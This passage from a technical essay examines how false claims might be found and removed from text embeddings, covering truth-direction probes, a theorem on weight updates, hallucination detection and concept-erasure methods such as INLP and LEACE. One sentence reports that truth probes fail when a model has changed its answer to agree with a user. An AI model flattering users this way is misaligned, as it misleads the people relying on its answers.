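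Exact addition does make sense if the vector counts mentions. According to Burris, the logician Theodore Hailperin interpreted Boole's algebra in a similar way in the 1970s. He assigned a whole number to each member of a class, so that x + x is a class with two copies of everything in it. Subtraction on such vectors removes one mention, so it would leave a copy of the false claim in "Curie, a Parisian by birth, was born in Paris". Subtracting a claim that the sentence never made would leave that claim with a count of −1. Boole had ruled out this case by allowing x − y only when y is contained in x.

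An editor might hope to separate content from wording with a linear map T, such as a projection onto a "content" subspace. In an exactly additive encoder, this is impossible. If T·E(s) depended only on what s claims, then

T·E(p) = T·E(p and p) = 2T·E(p)

and T·E(p) would be zero. A probe with a threshold could still detect whether the claim is present, since a threshold can treat one mention and two mentions alike.

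The error from counting a repeated claim twice may be small for ordinary sentences, particularly if only a vector's direction matters. In the additive Curie toy example, stating the prize claim twice changes (3, 2) to (4, 4), and the cosine between these vectors is 0.98. Few writers repeat a claim word for word, but partial overlap is much more common, so we should expect addition to work best for claims that have little in common and worst for claims that partly entail each other.

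### A theorem about weight updates

Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) prove a related result in *Dynamics Reveals Structure* about a different kind of vector, a small change to a language model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). They ask whether a change that affects one fact could automatically have the right effect on facts that follow from it. In practice, such changes often fail to do this.

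A fact in this setting consists of two entities and a relation between them. The model has a score for each fact, for instance the log-probability it assigns to the right answer. The feature of a fact p, written φ_p, is the gradient of its score, which lists how quickly the score rises or falls as each weight changes. For a small change Δ to the weights,

change in the score of p ≈ φ_p · Δ

Chang and colleagues tested this approximation on 100 facts in Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights. The approximation predicted the actual changes almost perfectly for small steps and failed only at the largest step they tried.

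The paper requires logic to hold for every possible update, not only for well-chosen ones. Any update that raises the score of p must therefore lower the score of "not p" by the same amount, so φ_(not p) = −φ_p. This condition can be met by itself, but the paper proves that if unrelated facts must also remain independent, each feature must be built from tensor products of one part for the pair of entities and another for the relation, and "not" must flip the sign of the relation's part.

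The conflict arises with "and", which the model needs to chain facts together. For example, "Curie was born in the capital of Poland" is true because she was born in Warsaw and Warsaw is the capital of Poland. Chang and colleagues assume that the feature of "p and q" depends only on the features of p and q, so φ_(p and q) = F(φ_p, φ_q) for some function F. The order of the inputs must not matter, and combining a feature with itself must return the same feature, a property called idempotence.

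They add an assumption called kernel stability. If a weighted sum of features is zero, it must stay zero when "and" joins each fact in the sum to the same further fact q. They argue that no small update can affect a combination that adds up to zero, so "and" shouldn't turn it into one that an update can affect.

Kernel stability makes F bilinear, meaning linear in each input separately. Doubling φ_p doubles the result, and flipping its sign flips the result's sign. Multiplication behaves this way but addition doesn't, since doubling the 3 in 3 + 5 doesn't double the total. The theorem therefore applies to rules for "and" that resemble multiplication, and it doesn't explain why plain addition fails.

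The proof is short. Write u for φ_p. By idempotence, F(u, u) = u. The feature of "not p" is −u, and "not p and not p" says the same as "not p", so F(−u, −u) = −u. But F is bilinear, so the two minus signs cancel:

F(−u, −u) = F(u, u) = u

Hence u = −u, and u = 0. Every fact has a zero feature, so to first order no update changes any score.

Boole's multiplication is also bilinear and idempotent, but it doesn't collapse, because his "not" is 1 − x, not −x. This difference disappears in gradients. If the score of "not p" is 1 minus the score of p, the constant 1 has zero gradient, so the gradient for "not p" is exactly the negative of the gradient for p. If the score of "p and q" is the product x·y, its gradient is x·φ_q + y·φ_p, which depends on the current scores as well as the features, whereas the theorem assumes that it depends only on the features. So a model's scores could follow Boole's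 logic perfectly at one moment without its gradients meeting the theorem's conditions.

Kernel stability is the assumption most open to doubt. It requires that, because the features of p and "not p" add up to zero, the features of "p and q" and "not p and q" also add up to zero for any q. An update that raises the score of "Curie was born in Paris and won two Nobel Prizes" would then have to lower the score of "Curie was not born in Paris and won two Nobel Prizes" by the same amount. But an update that makes the prizes more believable should raise both scores. One could reasonably take the theorem as a reason to reject the assumption. Chang and colleagues themselves call it a strong requirement, but defend it by arguing that without it "and" is no longer a well-defined operation on the features.

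They also measured how real models handle "not", using 410 pairs of prompts such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not". For both prompts in each pair, they computed the gradient of the log-probability of the first prompt's correct answer (here, "Paris") with respect to the weights of the last block of layers and the output layer. The two gradients should point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. The average cosine was 0.85 for Qwen3-4B, 0.86 for the larger Qwen3-30B and 0.62 for OLMo-3-7B. At a cosine of 0.85, if the two gradients are equally long, a small step along the first raises the log-probability of "Paris" after "is not" by 85% as much as after "is".

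Some of this similarity probably comes from the setup, because both prompts are scored on the same answer word and the weights nearest the output directly affect that word's probability. Comparing unrelated questions with the same answer would show how much of the 0.85 is related to negation.

The theorem also does not apply to the measured models, because their "not" is too far from a sign flip. Chang and colleagues show that the conflict persists when "not" only approximately flips the sign, as long as φ_(not p) misses −φ_p by less than about 0.56 of its length. This limit assumes an F that never lengthens its inputs' product, and it falls to about 0.09 if F can amplify tenfold. With a cosine of 0.85 and gradients of equal length, the miss is about 1.92 times the length, so the theorem places no limit on how these models handle "and".

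According to the paper, failing its condition "does not imply that propagation is impossible". A carefully chosen update might still reach the right consequences, and so might a series of larger steps that change the gradients. The paper's features also govern changes to a model's weights, whereas subtracting a vector from an embedding or a hidden state leaves the weights alone. Applying the theorem to sentence vectors would require an encoder in which adding "not" comes close to flipping the vector's sign, but negating the funding notice left its vector almost unchanged.

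## Finding the false claim with a truth direction

Someone has to identify a false claim before an editor can delete it. A reader can do this by checking the text against an encyclopedia, but a linear probe may also be able to do it using a truth direction in a language model's hidden states. However, researchers designed most of these probes to judge a statement as a whole, and deletion requires a judgment on each claim within it.

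### Three ways to obtain the direction

The simplest method takes the difference between two averages. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, recorded hidden states from the LLaMA-2 language models at the full stop of statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". They then computed

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the average over true statements and μ⁻ the average over false ones. If two true statements have the hidden states (3, 2) and (5, 0), and two false ones have (1, 2) and (−1, 0), the averages are (4, 1) and (0, 1), so θ = (4, 0). Only the first entry matters for truth. To turn θ into a probe, they subtract the overall average from each hidden state, call the result x, and compute

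p(x) = σ(θ · x), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any number into a probability, and zero becomes one half.

The second method is logistic regression. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) calculate the probability that a statement is true as σ(w · (h − μ)), where h is the statement's hidden state and μ is the average hidden state over the training statements. Training adjusts the weights w so that the probabilities fit the true and false labels as well as possible. The trained w is the truth direction.

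Logistic regression can find a direction that classifies well but that the model hardly uses. If the direction for another feature, such as topic, isn't perpendicular to the truth direction, the regression tilts w away from the truth direction to avoid picking up that feature. Marks and Tegmark checked for this by adding each direction to the hidden states of false statements about Spanish words and measuring how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model answered "TRUE" as confidently as it does for true statements. With directions learned from statements about cities, the difference of averages scored 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter model and logistic regression only 0.13, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model the scores were 0.58 and 0.55.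 Accuracy alone is therefore not enough for choosing a direction to edit with.

The third method needs no labels. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as contrast-consistent search, and Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, give its formula. Each statement comes in an affirmative version x⁺ and a negated version x⁻, and training minimizes the average of

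[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for every statement, so the second term penalizes probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01. But 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01, so someone still has to work out which end of the direction means "true".

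*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes another method that uses no labels. It takes pairs of nearly identical statements, one true and one false, and finds the main direction of the differences between their hidden states. This method also doesn't determine which end of the direction corresponds to true statements.

### The trouble with "not"

Burns and colleagues' probes often did better than asking the model directly. In 2023, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reproduced this work and a nonlinear probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. According to Schouten and colleagues, the probes failed on negated statements even when the training data included negations. Levinstein and Herrmann suspected that such probes might track something that only correlates with truth, such as what people commonly believe.

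Marks and Tegmark suggested a more specific cause, which they call "close association". Beijing and China are closely associated, so a probe for association would label both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China" as true, even though the second is false. The probability a model assigns to a text has the same weakness. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, it correlated with truth at 0.85 for statements about cities and at −0.63 for their negations. Training probes on both statements and their negations reduced the problem, and these probes transferred better to negated statements on other topics.

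The statements' wording doesn't explain this transfer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier only on short word sequences and gave it the same tests. When the classifier was trained on statements about which number is larger or smaller and tested on Spanish words, it scored 0.49, which is chance, while the published probes scored 0.97.

In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed that truth occupies two dimensions. Their account can be written compactly. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Truth then shifts the hidden state by

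t·g + t·s·d

where g is a general truth direction and d is one that reverses when the statement contains "not". A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction g + d. A true negated statement shifts the hidden state by g − d, so it scores

(g + d) · (g − d) = ‖g‖² − ‖d‖²

If d is longer than g, the score is negative, and the probe calls true negations false.

This happens only in some layers. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on affirmative statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 on, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly on new affirmative statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUC on negated statements was about 0, meaning that they ranked nearly all false negations above the true ones. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction about 10%.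 At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third. In later layers the general direction dominated, and the probes handled negations well. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage of the model's processing, not a fixed property of truth.

### One verdict for "p and q"

What would a perfect probe reveal about a sentence with two claims? Marks and Tegmark built a set of conjunctions of the form "It is the case both that p and that q". They made each claim true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), independently of the other, so that half of the conjunctions are true.

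| p | q | "p and q" | Share of the conjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | 50% |
| True | False | False | 21% |
| False | True | False | 21% |
| False | False | False | 9% |

"Curie was born in Paris and won two Nobel Prizes" belongs in the third row, and "Curie was born in Warsaw and won nine Nobel Prizes" belongs in the second. The editor should delete the first claim from the Paris sentence and the second claim from the Warsaw sentence, but a perfect probe would classify both sentences simply as "false". If the editor deleted the first claim from every sentence classified as "false", 41% of the deleted claims would be true.

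The hidden state at the end of the sentence contains information about both claims. Poulis and colleagues report near-perfect separation of true and false two-fact conjunctions from the early to middle layers on. If their conjunctions had the proportions in the table, a probe that responded only to the second claim could reach an AUC of only 0.79, because it would accept every sentence in the third row.

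The final hidden state may even represent the truth of p and q separately, with the probe combining the two. Suppose the state includes a vector u when p is true and a vector v when q is true, with u and v at right angles and equally long. The average over true conjunctions is then u + v, and the average over false ones is 0.41(u + v), so the difference is 0.59(u + v). Along this direction, the second and third rows of the table get identical scores, although one contains u and the other contains v. A probe trained on the truth of p alone would find u instead. The probe combines the two claims because its labels mark only whether the whole conjunction is true. Someone could relabel the same statements claim by claim to check whether the hidden states represent each claim's truth separately.

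A probe trained on single claims still judges a compound sentence as a whole if it reads the end of the sentence. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on single statements in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on statements joined by "and" or "or". The probes did better than chance on both, and notably better on "and" than on "or" for three of the six topics. Such a probe is even less useful to an editor when the claims are joined by "or", because one true half makes the whole statement true, so a correct verdict doesn't reveal that the other half is false.

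### Looking for a verdict in each clause

A probe could read the end of each clause instead of only the end of the sentence. These language models process text from left to right, so hidden states over the first clause can't depend on the second. The score at the end of the second clause must also depend only on the second claim, which is harder to achieve. A direct test would score each clause separately in all four rows of the table.

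Models sometimes seem to store information about a claim where the claim ends. Marks and Tegmark took the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and replaced its hidden states, one at a time, with those from the same statement about Toronto. The replacements pushed the model towards "TRUE" at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement (its last word and full stop), and the answer itself. They cite earlier work that found information about clauses stored at the punctuation that ends them. In "Marie Curie, who was born in Paris, won two Nobel Prizes", the second comma would be the natural place to look for information about whether she was born in Paris. But the largest LLaMA-2 model stored information at the final full stop for statements about cities and not for Spanish words, so punctuation isn't always a reliable place to look.

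Reusing a whole-sentence probe on every word is also risky. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, show that such probes confidently classify words like "the" and "city" as true or false, even though a statement like "The city of Riga is in Latvia" can't be either until "Latvia". Their own method uses only a label for the whole statement, but it processes all the tokens, selects the most informative ones after the claim is complete, and trains on those.

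Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, come closer to separate verdicts by labelling individual tokens. They had models write long answers on topics such as biographies and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then marked each name, date, citation or other entity as supported or unsupported. A linear probe computes

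p_i = σ(w · h_i + b)

for every token i, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens. For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe's AUC was 0.87. An alternative that measures how much the meaning of the model's answers varies when it answers repeatedly reached 0.71.

The probe can also locate an error within a phrase. An annotator may mark "born in 2002" as false when only the last digits are wrong, so the probe is trained to give at least one token in a false phrase a high score. Every token in a supported phrase should score low. In the Curie sentence, the probe would ideally give "Paris" a high score and every token in "two Nobel Prizes" a low one.

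This result doesn't show that the probe can judge each claim separately. The AUC pools entities from many answers, so it rises when the probe ranks an invented name in a poor answer above a real one in a good answer, but an editor needs the ranking to hold within one sentence. The labels are also noisy. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Some claims also have no entity of their own, such as the explanation in "Curie spoke French because she was born in Paris".

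Other work also moves away from whole-sentence scores. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) marks false passages token by token and notes that a single score for a claim cannot be mapped onto tokens. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that linear probes miss subtle errors surrounded by accurate text, and replaces them with a small nonlinear network. The network might find more errors, but it would no longer give the editor a single direction to subtract or project out.

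Token-level probes help only if the editor has hidden states for each token, which a stored sentence embedding doesn't provide.

### How general the direction is

A truth direction that worked only for simple facts about cities would have limited use, so Poulis and colleagues tested nine kinds of statement.

| Task | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | Paris is in France. |
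| F1 | One negated fact | Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Munich, Athens, Dortmund, Paris, Beijing. |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Berlin, Athens, Munich, Paris, Boston, Beijing. |
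| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

Probes trained and tested on the same task separated true from false almost perfectly on F0 to F3, from the early to middle layers. F3 is one of the easy tasks because a model can check two cities without really counting. In the other tasks, the direction appeared only in later layers and was weaker. At layer 25, a probe trained on F4 reached an AUC of 0.82 on F4, but one trained on F3 reached only 0.57. Probes trained on A1 were less accurate on A2 and even less accurate on A3, and those trained on A2 scored below 0.65 on A3.

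Most compound sentences don't require counting, because one false claim is enough to make the sentence false. But F2 only goes up to two claims, and a typical Wikipedia sentence has about four. Some ordinary claims also require a calculation, such as subtracting 1903 from 1911 to check "Curie won her second Nobel Prize eight years after her first", and a direction learned from simple facts may not work for them.

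The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a statement was correct, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the question. An editor should therefore learn the direction under the same conditions as the edit. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) takes a similar precaution with layers, fitting a separate direction at each one from 64 true and 64 false arithmetic statements. It accepts a layer only if its direction reaches an AUC of at least 0.90 on held-out statements.

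The choice of model also matters. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes beat chance on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, on four for Llama-3.1-8B and on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the models' capability, which is probably part of the explanation. But they picked one layer per model, and for Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 12, where the general and reversing directions are about equally strong. By the formula above, a probe trained on affirmative statements should then perform close to chance on negations, so we would expect a result like four topics above chance and two below. A later layer might have given a better result.

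Bao and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the probes had created the direction themselves. On statements about animals, probes on Llama-3.1-8B had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58 when the model's weights were random, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

A model may have several truth directions. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) searched for sets of perpendicular directions that change a model's answers to simple statements. Adding one of these directions should turn "No" into "Yes" for a false statement, and removing it should turn "Yes" into "No" for a true one. The researchers then tested random mixtures of the directions in each set. In Qwen2.5-7B, mixtures of up to five directions changed every answer. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the share of answers changed fell from 100% with one or two directions to 27% with five. Since the search rewarded changes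 between "Yes" and "No", some of the directions may affect the choice of answer more than the model's assessment of the statement. The directions also don't correspond to different claims in a sentence, so an editor can't use them to tell which claim to delete.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have both general and domain-specific truth directions. They collected five kinds of statements: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but were barely better than chance (AUCs around 0.55) when a model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the data together worked in every domain, so there was a general direction that training on one kind of statement hadn't found. After projecting out the general directions, Ying and colleagues still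 found directions that worked in one domain and were near chance in the others.

The narrow directions were better for changing behaviour. Ying and colleagues added directions of both kinds to Llama-3.1-8B while it processed factual questions, and measured the difference in log-probability between the right answer and a wrong answer of the same type. The narrow directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds of the right answer by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the comparison favours the narrow directions, because the test contained only facts while the general direction was also fitted to cases of agreeing with users.

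With narrow directions, we could in principle test different kinds of claims separately. If a sentence combined a claim about Curie with a claim about Frodo, one direction might respond to the historical claim and another to the fictional one. This doesn't help with the Curie sentence, because the claims about her birthplace and her prizes are both historical.

### Why models track truth

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models trained only to predict text track whether statements are true because false statements tend to appear together. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to call the Earth flat, so detecting the first falsehood helps a model predict the second.

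They built a small model to show how this could work. Each training text has two subjects and two attributes, such as "France's capital, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are very many possible attributes, a model that knows which case it is in saves

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the second attribute. This is a full bit if half the texts are true and only 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even at 99%, the small model learned to separate true texts from false ones. It memorized the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and the truth direction appeared after about 7,500.

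In the simplest version of this model, the truth direction comes from comparing the attribute in the text with the one stored in the network. "France's capital" retrieves the stored answer, and the attribute in the text is added with the opposite sign. The two largely cancel if the text gives "Paris" but not if it gives "Rome", so the false statement produces a longer vector. The network then rescales all vectors to the same length, which makes the rest of the vector relatively larger after a true statement. As a result, the network predicts the next fact more confidently after a true statement, and a linear probe can distinguish true statements from false ones.

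The evidence that falsehoods cluster is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. About 2.1% of the events were labelled as not having happened. If an article contained one such event, the chance that another event in it had the same label rose to about 4.3%. However, a sentence about an event that didn't happen can be true, such as "The talks did not take place." The figures may therefore show that negated events cluster, which would not give a model the same reason to track truth.

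### Whether one false clause colours its neighbours

If a model keeps a shared truth signal, a false claim about Paris could affect how it processes the prizes. Ravfogel and colleagues found such an effect when they gave Llama-3-8B statements about which languages people spoke and had it predict the last word. After two false statements, the probability of the correct answer was about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones. Shifting the hidden states towards the "true" side raised that probability, which suggests that the truth direction accounts for some of the effect.

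The experiment measured the model's predictions, not a probe's score on a true clause that follows a false one. Two false sentences in a row are also a stronger sign of an unreliable source than one wrong birthplace. Still, the experiment gives a reason to expect false alarms in later clauses. An editor could measure them by comparing a probe's score over "won two Nobel Prizes" after "who was born in Paris" and after "who was born in Warsaw". The prize claim is the same in both sentences, so any difference in score comes from the birthplace.

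Schouten and colleagues measured how much a preceding sentence changes the probability a probe assigns to the next sentence being true. For example, the probability that New York's shortest day is in December should rise after the statement that New York is in the northern hemisphere. It did, even with probes trained only on statements without context. But with those probes, an unrelated sentence often changed the probability about as much as the relevant one. In Llama-2-7b, training on statements with context reduced the effect of unrelated sentences to between 0.56 and 0.79 of the relevant sentence's effect, depending on the data and the probe. So even a true but irrelevant clause can change the score a probe gives to the clause next to it.

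A false claim can also make another false claim look true. Suppose a sentence says that Curie was born in Paris and was therefore born in France. The second claim follows from the first, so a model that treats earlier text as true may represent the second claim as true too. Schouten and colleagues found that, in its later layers, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model leaned more towards treating earlier assertions as true after it was trained to follow instructions than before. In Llama-2-13b, they also moved the hidden states of an affirmed premise towards "false". The probability of statements that followed from the premise fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of statements that contradicted it rose. Changing whether a model represents one claim as true can therefore change how it represents others, which is useful when they depend on that claim but harmful when they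 should stay the same.

### Claims that are neither true nor false

Most of these probes can only label a claim true or false, even when its subject is missing from the model's training data. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested probes on statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Ordinary probes often confidently labeled these statements true or false. Across 16 models, they found a third signal for "neither", and truth and falsehood were not simply opposite ends of one line. Their method therefore trains separate probes for true, false and neither, and combines the results. A "neither" label would help an editor avoid deleting a correct birthplace just because the person was missing from the model's training data.

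A claim can also be neither true nor false when all the facts are known. In *Neither True nor False*, Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) give the example of five patients who took a drug, of whom three improved and two didn't. Neither "the patients improved" nor "the patients didn't improve" is true. They asked seven language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 100 such situations. On average, the models answered "neither" to both sentences in only 5% of the situations and called the negated sentence false in 84%.

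These were the models' outputs, so their hidden states might still distinguish the mixed case. But contrast-consistent search would have trouble detecting that case, because it requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1, and here neither is true. The sentence about the patients has the same problem as "p and q", since it combines five separate outcomes into one claim. An editor who deleted "the patients improved" because it scored low on a probe would also lose the information that three of them did.

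## Removing a direction by projection

Once someone has found the false claim, the claim still has to come out of the vector. Search engineers faced a simpler version of this problem more than twenty years ago. A user interested in spiders might search for "web NOT internet", but discarding every page that contains the word "internet" still leaves plenty of pages about browsers and servers. Widdows (2003), in *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval*, removed the unwanted meaning from the query's vector before the search. For a query a and an unwanted term b, the new query is

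a NOT b = a − (a · b / b · b) b

This is the projection formula again. The fraction is the only multiple of b that leaves a result at right angles to b.

In *Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence*, Widdows, Kitto and Cohen (2021) use the word "suit" to explain why this works. If a text collection uses the word for both lawsuits and clothes, its vector is roughly the sum of a legal part and a clothing part. Projecting out "lawsuit" removes most of the legal part, including much of what "suit" shares with related legal terms that the user never mentioned. In retrieval experiments, projection returned synonyms and neighbours of the unwanted word up to 76% less often than ordinary keyword exclusion did.

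That helps a search engine but could be a problem when deleting a claim. An editor who projects out "Curie was born in Paris" may also weaken whatever the sentence says about France or the Sorbonne.

### A "not" that means "unrelated"

The formula comes from quantum logic, which Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann described in 1936. Ordinary logic can represent a statement as a set of cases, and "not" as all the other cases. Quantum logic uses subspaces instead, such as lines and planes through the origin. "Not b" is everything at right angles to b, and "a or b" is the plane through a and b. A vector can therefore lie in neither "b" nor "not b". Widdows and colleagues illustrate "or" with a sentence about a journey of "70 or 80 miles" and buses that leave "at 9am or 11am". A distance of 74 miles fits the first phrase, but nobody would expect a 10am bus from the second. The plane includes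 vectors between a and b, so it suits the first kind of "or" better. These operations don't depend on physics, and Hermann Grassmann had discussed them in the 1860s.

This "not" is closer to deletion than to negation. The projected query has zero similarity to "internet", so it is unrelated to the internet rather than opposed to it.

If a sentence has two false claims, the editor has to project out the whole plane through their vectors. In *Orthogonal negation for document re-ranking*, Basile, Caputo and Semeraro use a shortcut to remove several unwanted documents from a query. They add up the documents' vectors and project out the sum. Suppose the unwanted vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the query is (1, 0, 1). Projecting out their sum, (1, 1, 0), gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), which still contains half of the first unwanted vector and now has a negative amount of the second. Projecting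 out the plane instead gives (0, 0, 1).

Even with this shortcut, projection did better than subtraction in their tests. They scored rankings by mean average precision, which is 1 when all the relevant documents come first. The original ranking scored 0.41. With known irrelevant documents as the unwanted ones, subtracting their average raised the score to 0.59, and projection raised it to 0.66. Some of this gap isn't due to the removal method, because the two systems already differed by 0.016 when there was nothing to remove.

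### The same edit in numbers

Suppose the false claim has the vector u = (1, 0) and everything else in the sentence has the vector v = (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder adds them, the sentence's vector is (1.6, 0.8). The editor wants to recover v. The table also shows what happens if the encoder gives the claim more or less weight, or if the sentence never made the claim.

| Sentence | Vector | After subtracting u | After projecting out u |
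|---|---|---|---|
| u + v | (1.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| ½u + v | (1.1, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| 2u + v | (2.6, 0.8) | (1.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| v alone | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.4, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |

Subtraction returns v exactly only in the first row, where the editor has both the right vector and the right strength. Projection needs only the direction of u and gives the same result in every row. That result is wrong because projection also removes v's own component of 0.6 along u.

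If the direction is right, subtraction is more accurate than projection as long as the editor's estimate of the claim's strength is off by less than 0.6. The error after subtraction equals the error in that estimate, while the error after projection is always 0.6.

Projection can give a worse cosine than leaving the sentence unedited. The unedited sentence (1.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.89 with v, while the projected vector (0, 0.8) has a cosine of only 0.80. Projection reduces the distance to v from 1 to 0.6, but a search index that ranks by cosine would still treat the edited vector as a worse match for the remainder than the original.

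The damage depends on how much the claim overlaps with the rest of the sentence. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016, so projecting out an unrelated claim would barely change the rest of the sentence's vector. Two claims about Curie overlap more because they share a subject and, in many encoders, the large component common to all texts. The editor can at least subtract the average embedding first, so that the projection doesn't remove the common component too.

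A third operation avoids the damage in this example. An ordinary projection moves a vector to the nearest point at right angles to u. An oblique projection also removes u, but it slides the vector along u until it reaches some other chosen line. Here, the map

(x₁, x₂) → (0.75x₂, x₂)

sends u to zero and leaves v unchanged, so it returns (0.6, 0.8) in every row of the table. The catch is that the editor has to know the direction of v, which is the remainder. More advanced methods estimate a suitable angle from data.

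### Learning the direction from examples

The direction u is usually unknown, so researchers who want to remove an attribute such as gender from embeddings collect many labelled examples and look for directions that predict the label. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) describes the main methods.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute and projects out the direction of the classifier's weights. It repeats both steps on the resulting vectors until a linear classifier can no longer predict the attribute. One round is often not enough. Suppose the vectors with the attribute average (1, 1) and those without it average (−1, −1), and the classifier uses only the first entry. Projecting out (1, 0) leaves averages of (0, 1) and (0, −1), which a new classifier can still separate.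 A second round would remove the other entry too, leaving every vector at zero.

Mean projection removes the difference between the two averages instead. In this example, it projects out the direction (1, 1), which makes both averages (0, 0) in one step and keeps everything along (1, −1).

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE) as a game. One side trains a linear predictor to recover the attribute, and the other adjusts a projection to prevent it. The projection can remove only a fixed number of dimensions, which limits the damage to the rest of the vector.

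INLP can do a lot of damage to a model's representations. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used it to remove information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from BERT's hidden states. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by always choosing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) also reports that INLP changed the model much more than mean projection or LEACE did, though all three greatly reduced a classifier's accuracy.

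### What LEACE guarantees

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the attribute from the edited vectors better than one that ignores the vectors and always gives the same output. This holds for every convex loss, including the losses usually used to train linear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues prove that the guarantee is equivalent to every class having the same mean vector after the edit.

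One half of the proof is easy to follow. With a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss over a class is at least as high as its loss on the class's mean vector. If all the classes have the same mean, the classifier can therefore do no better than one that gives the same answer for every input.

Many edits make the class means equal, and LEACE is the one that moves the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance. Its formula is

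r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the mean of all the vectors. W whitens the data, P projects onto the directions in which the whitened class means differ, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. With two classes and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − c(x)·δ, with c(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

where δ is the difference between the class means. So LEACE subtracts a multiple of a fixed vector, just as Widdows's formula does. The difference is in how it calculates the multiple. Widdows uses a plain dot product, which also counts whatever the rest of the sentence has along that direction. LEACE uses the covariances to discount that overlap, which generally makes it an oblique projection.

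The angle of the projection matters in practice. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA-7B and measured how well the model predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). The model scored 0.69 both unedited and with random directions removed. LEACE raised the score to 1.73. A similar method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features raised it to 3.24, which is worse than guessing each token from its frequency alone.

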